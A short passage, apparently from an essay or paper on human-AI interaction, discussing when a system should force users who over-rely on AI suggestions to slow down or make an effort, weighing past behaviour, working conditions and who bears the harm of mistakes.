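Past behaviour is a better basis than a trait for choosing whom to force, because it shows overreliance directly and people can change how they behave. A system could stop interrupting someone who had rejected several wrong suggestions in a row. But overreliance may also be a response to working conditions. In the alien experiment, overreliers reported less effort and less time pressure than the others, but also feeling they had less choice in what they were doing. Taking the AI away from them might improve their accuracy but leave them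 with even less control.

Whether to force a user also depends on who would suffer from a mistake. A hospital can reasonably require extra effort from a doctor who often accepts wrong diagnoses, because patients bear the harm. It should tell her why and let her challenge its judgment of her, particularly if that judgment rests on two probe questions. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan her own holiday bears most of the harm from its mistakes herself, so a designer has much less reason to force her and could let her turn the pauses off.
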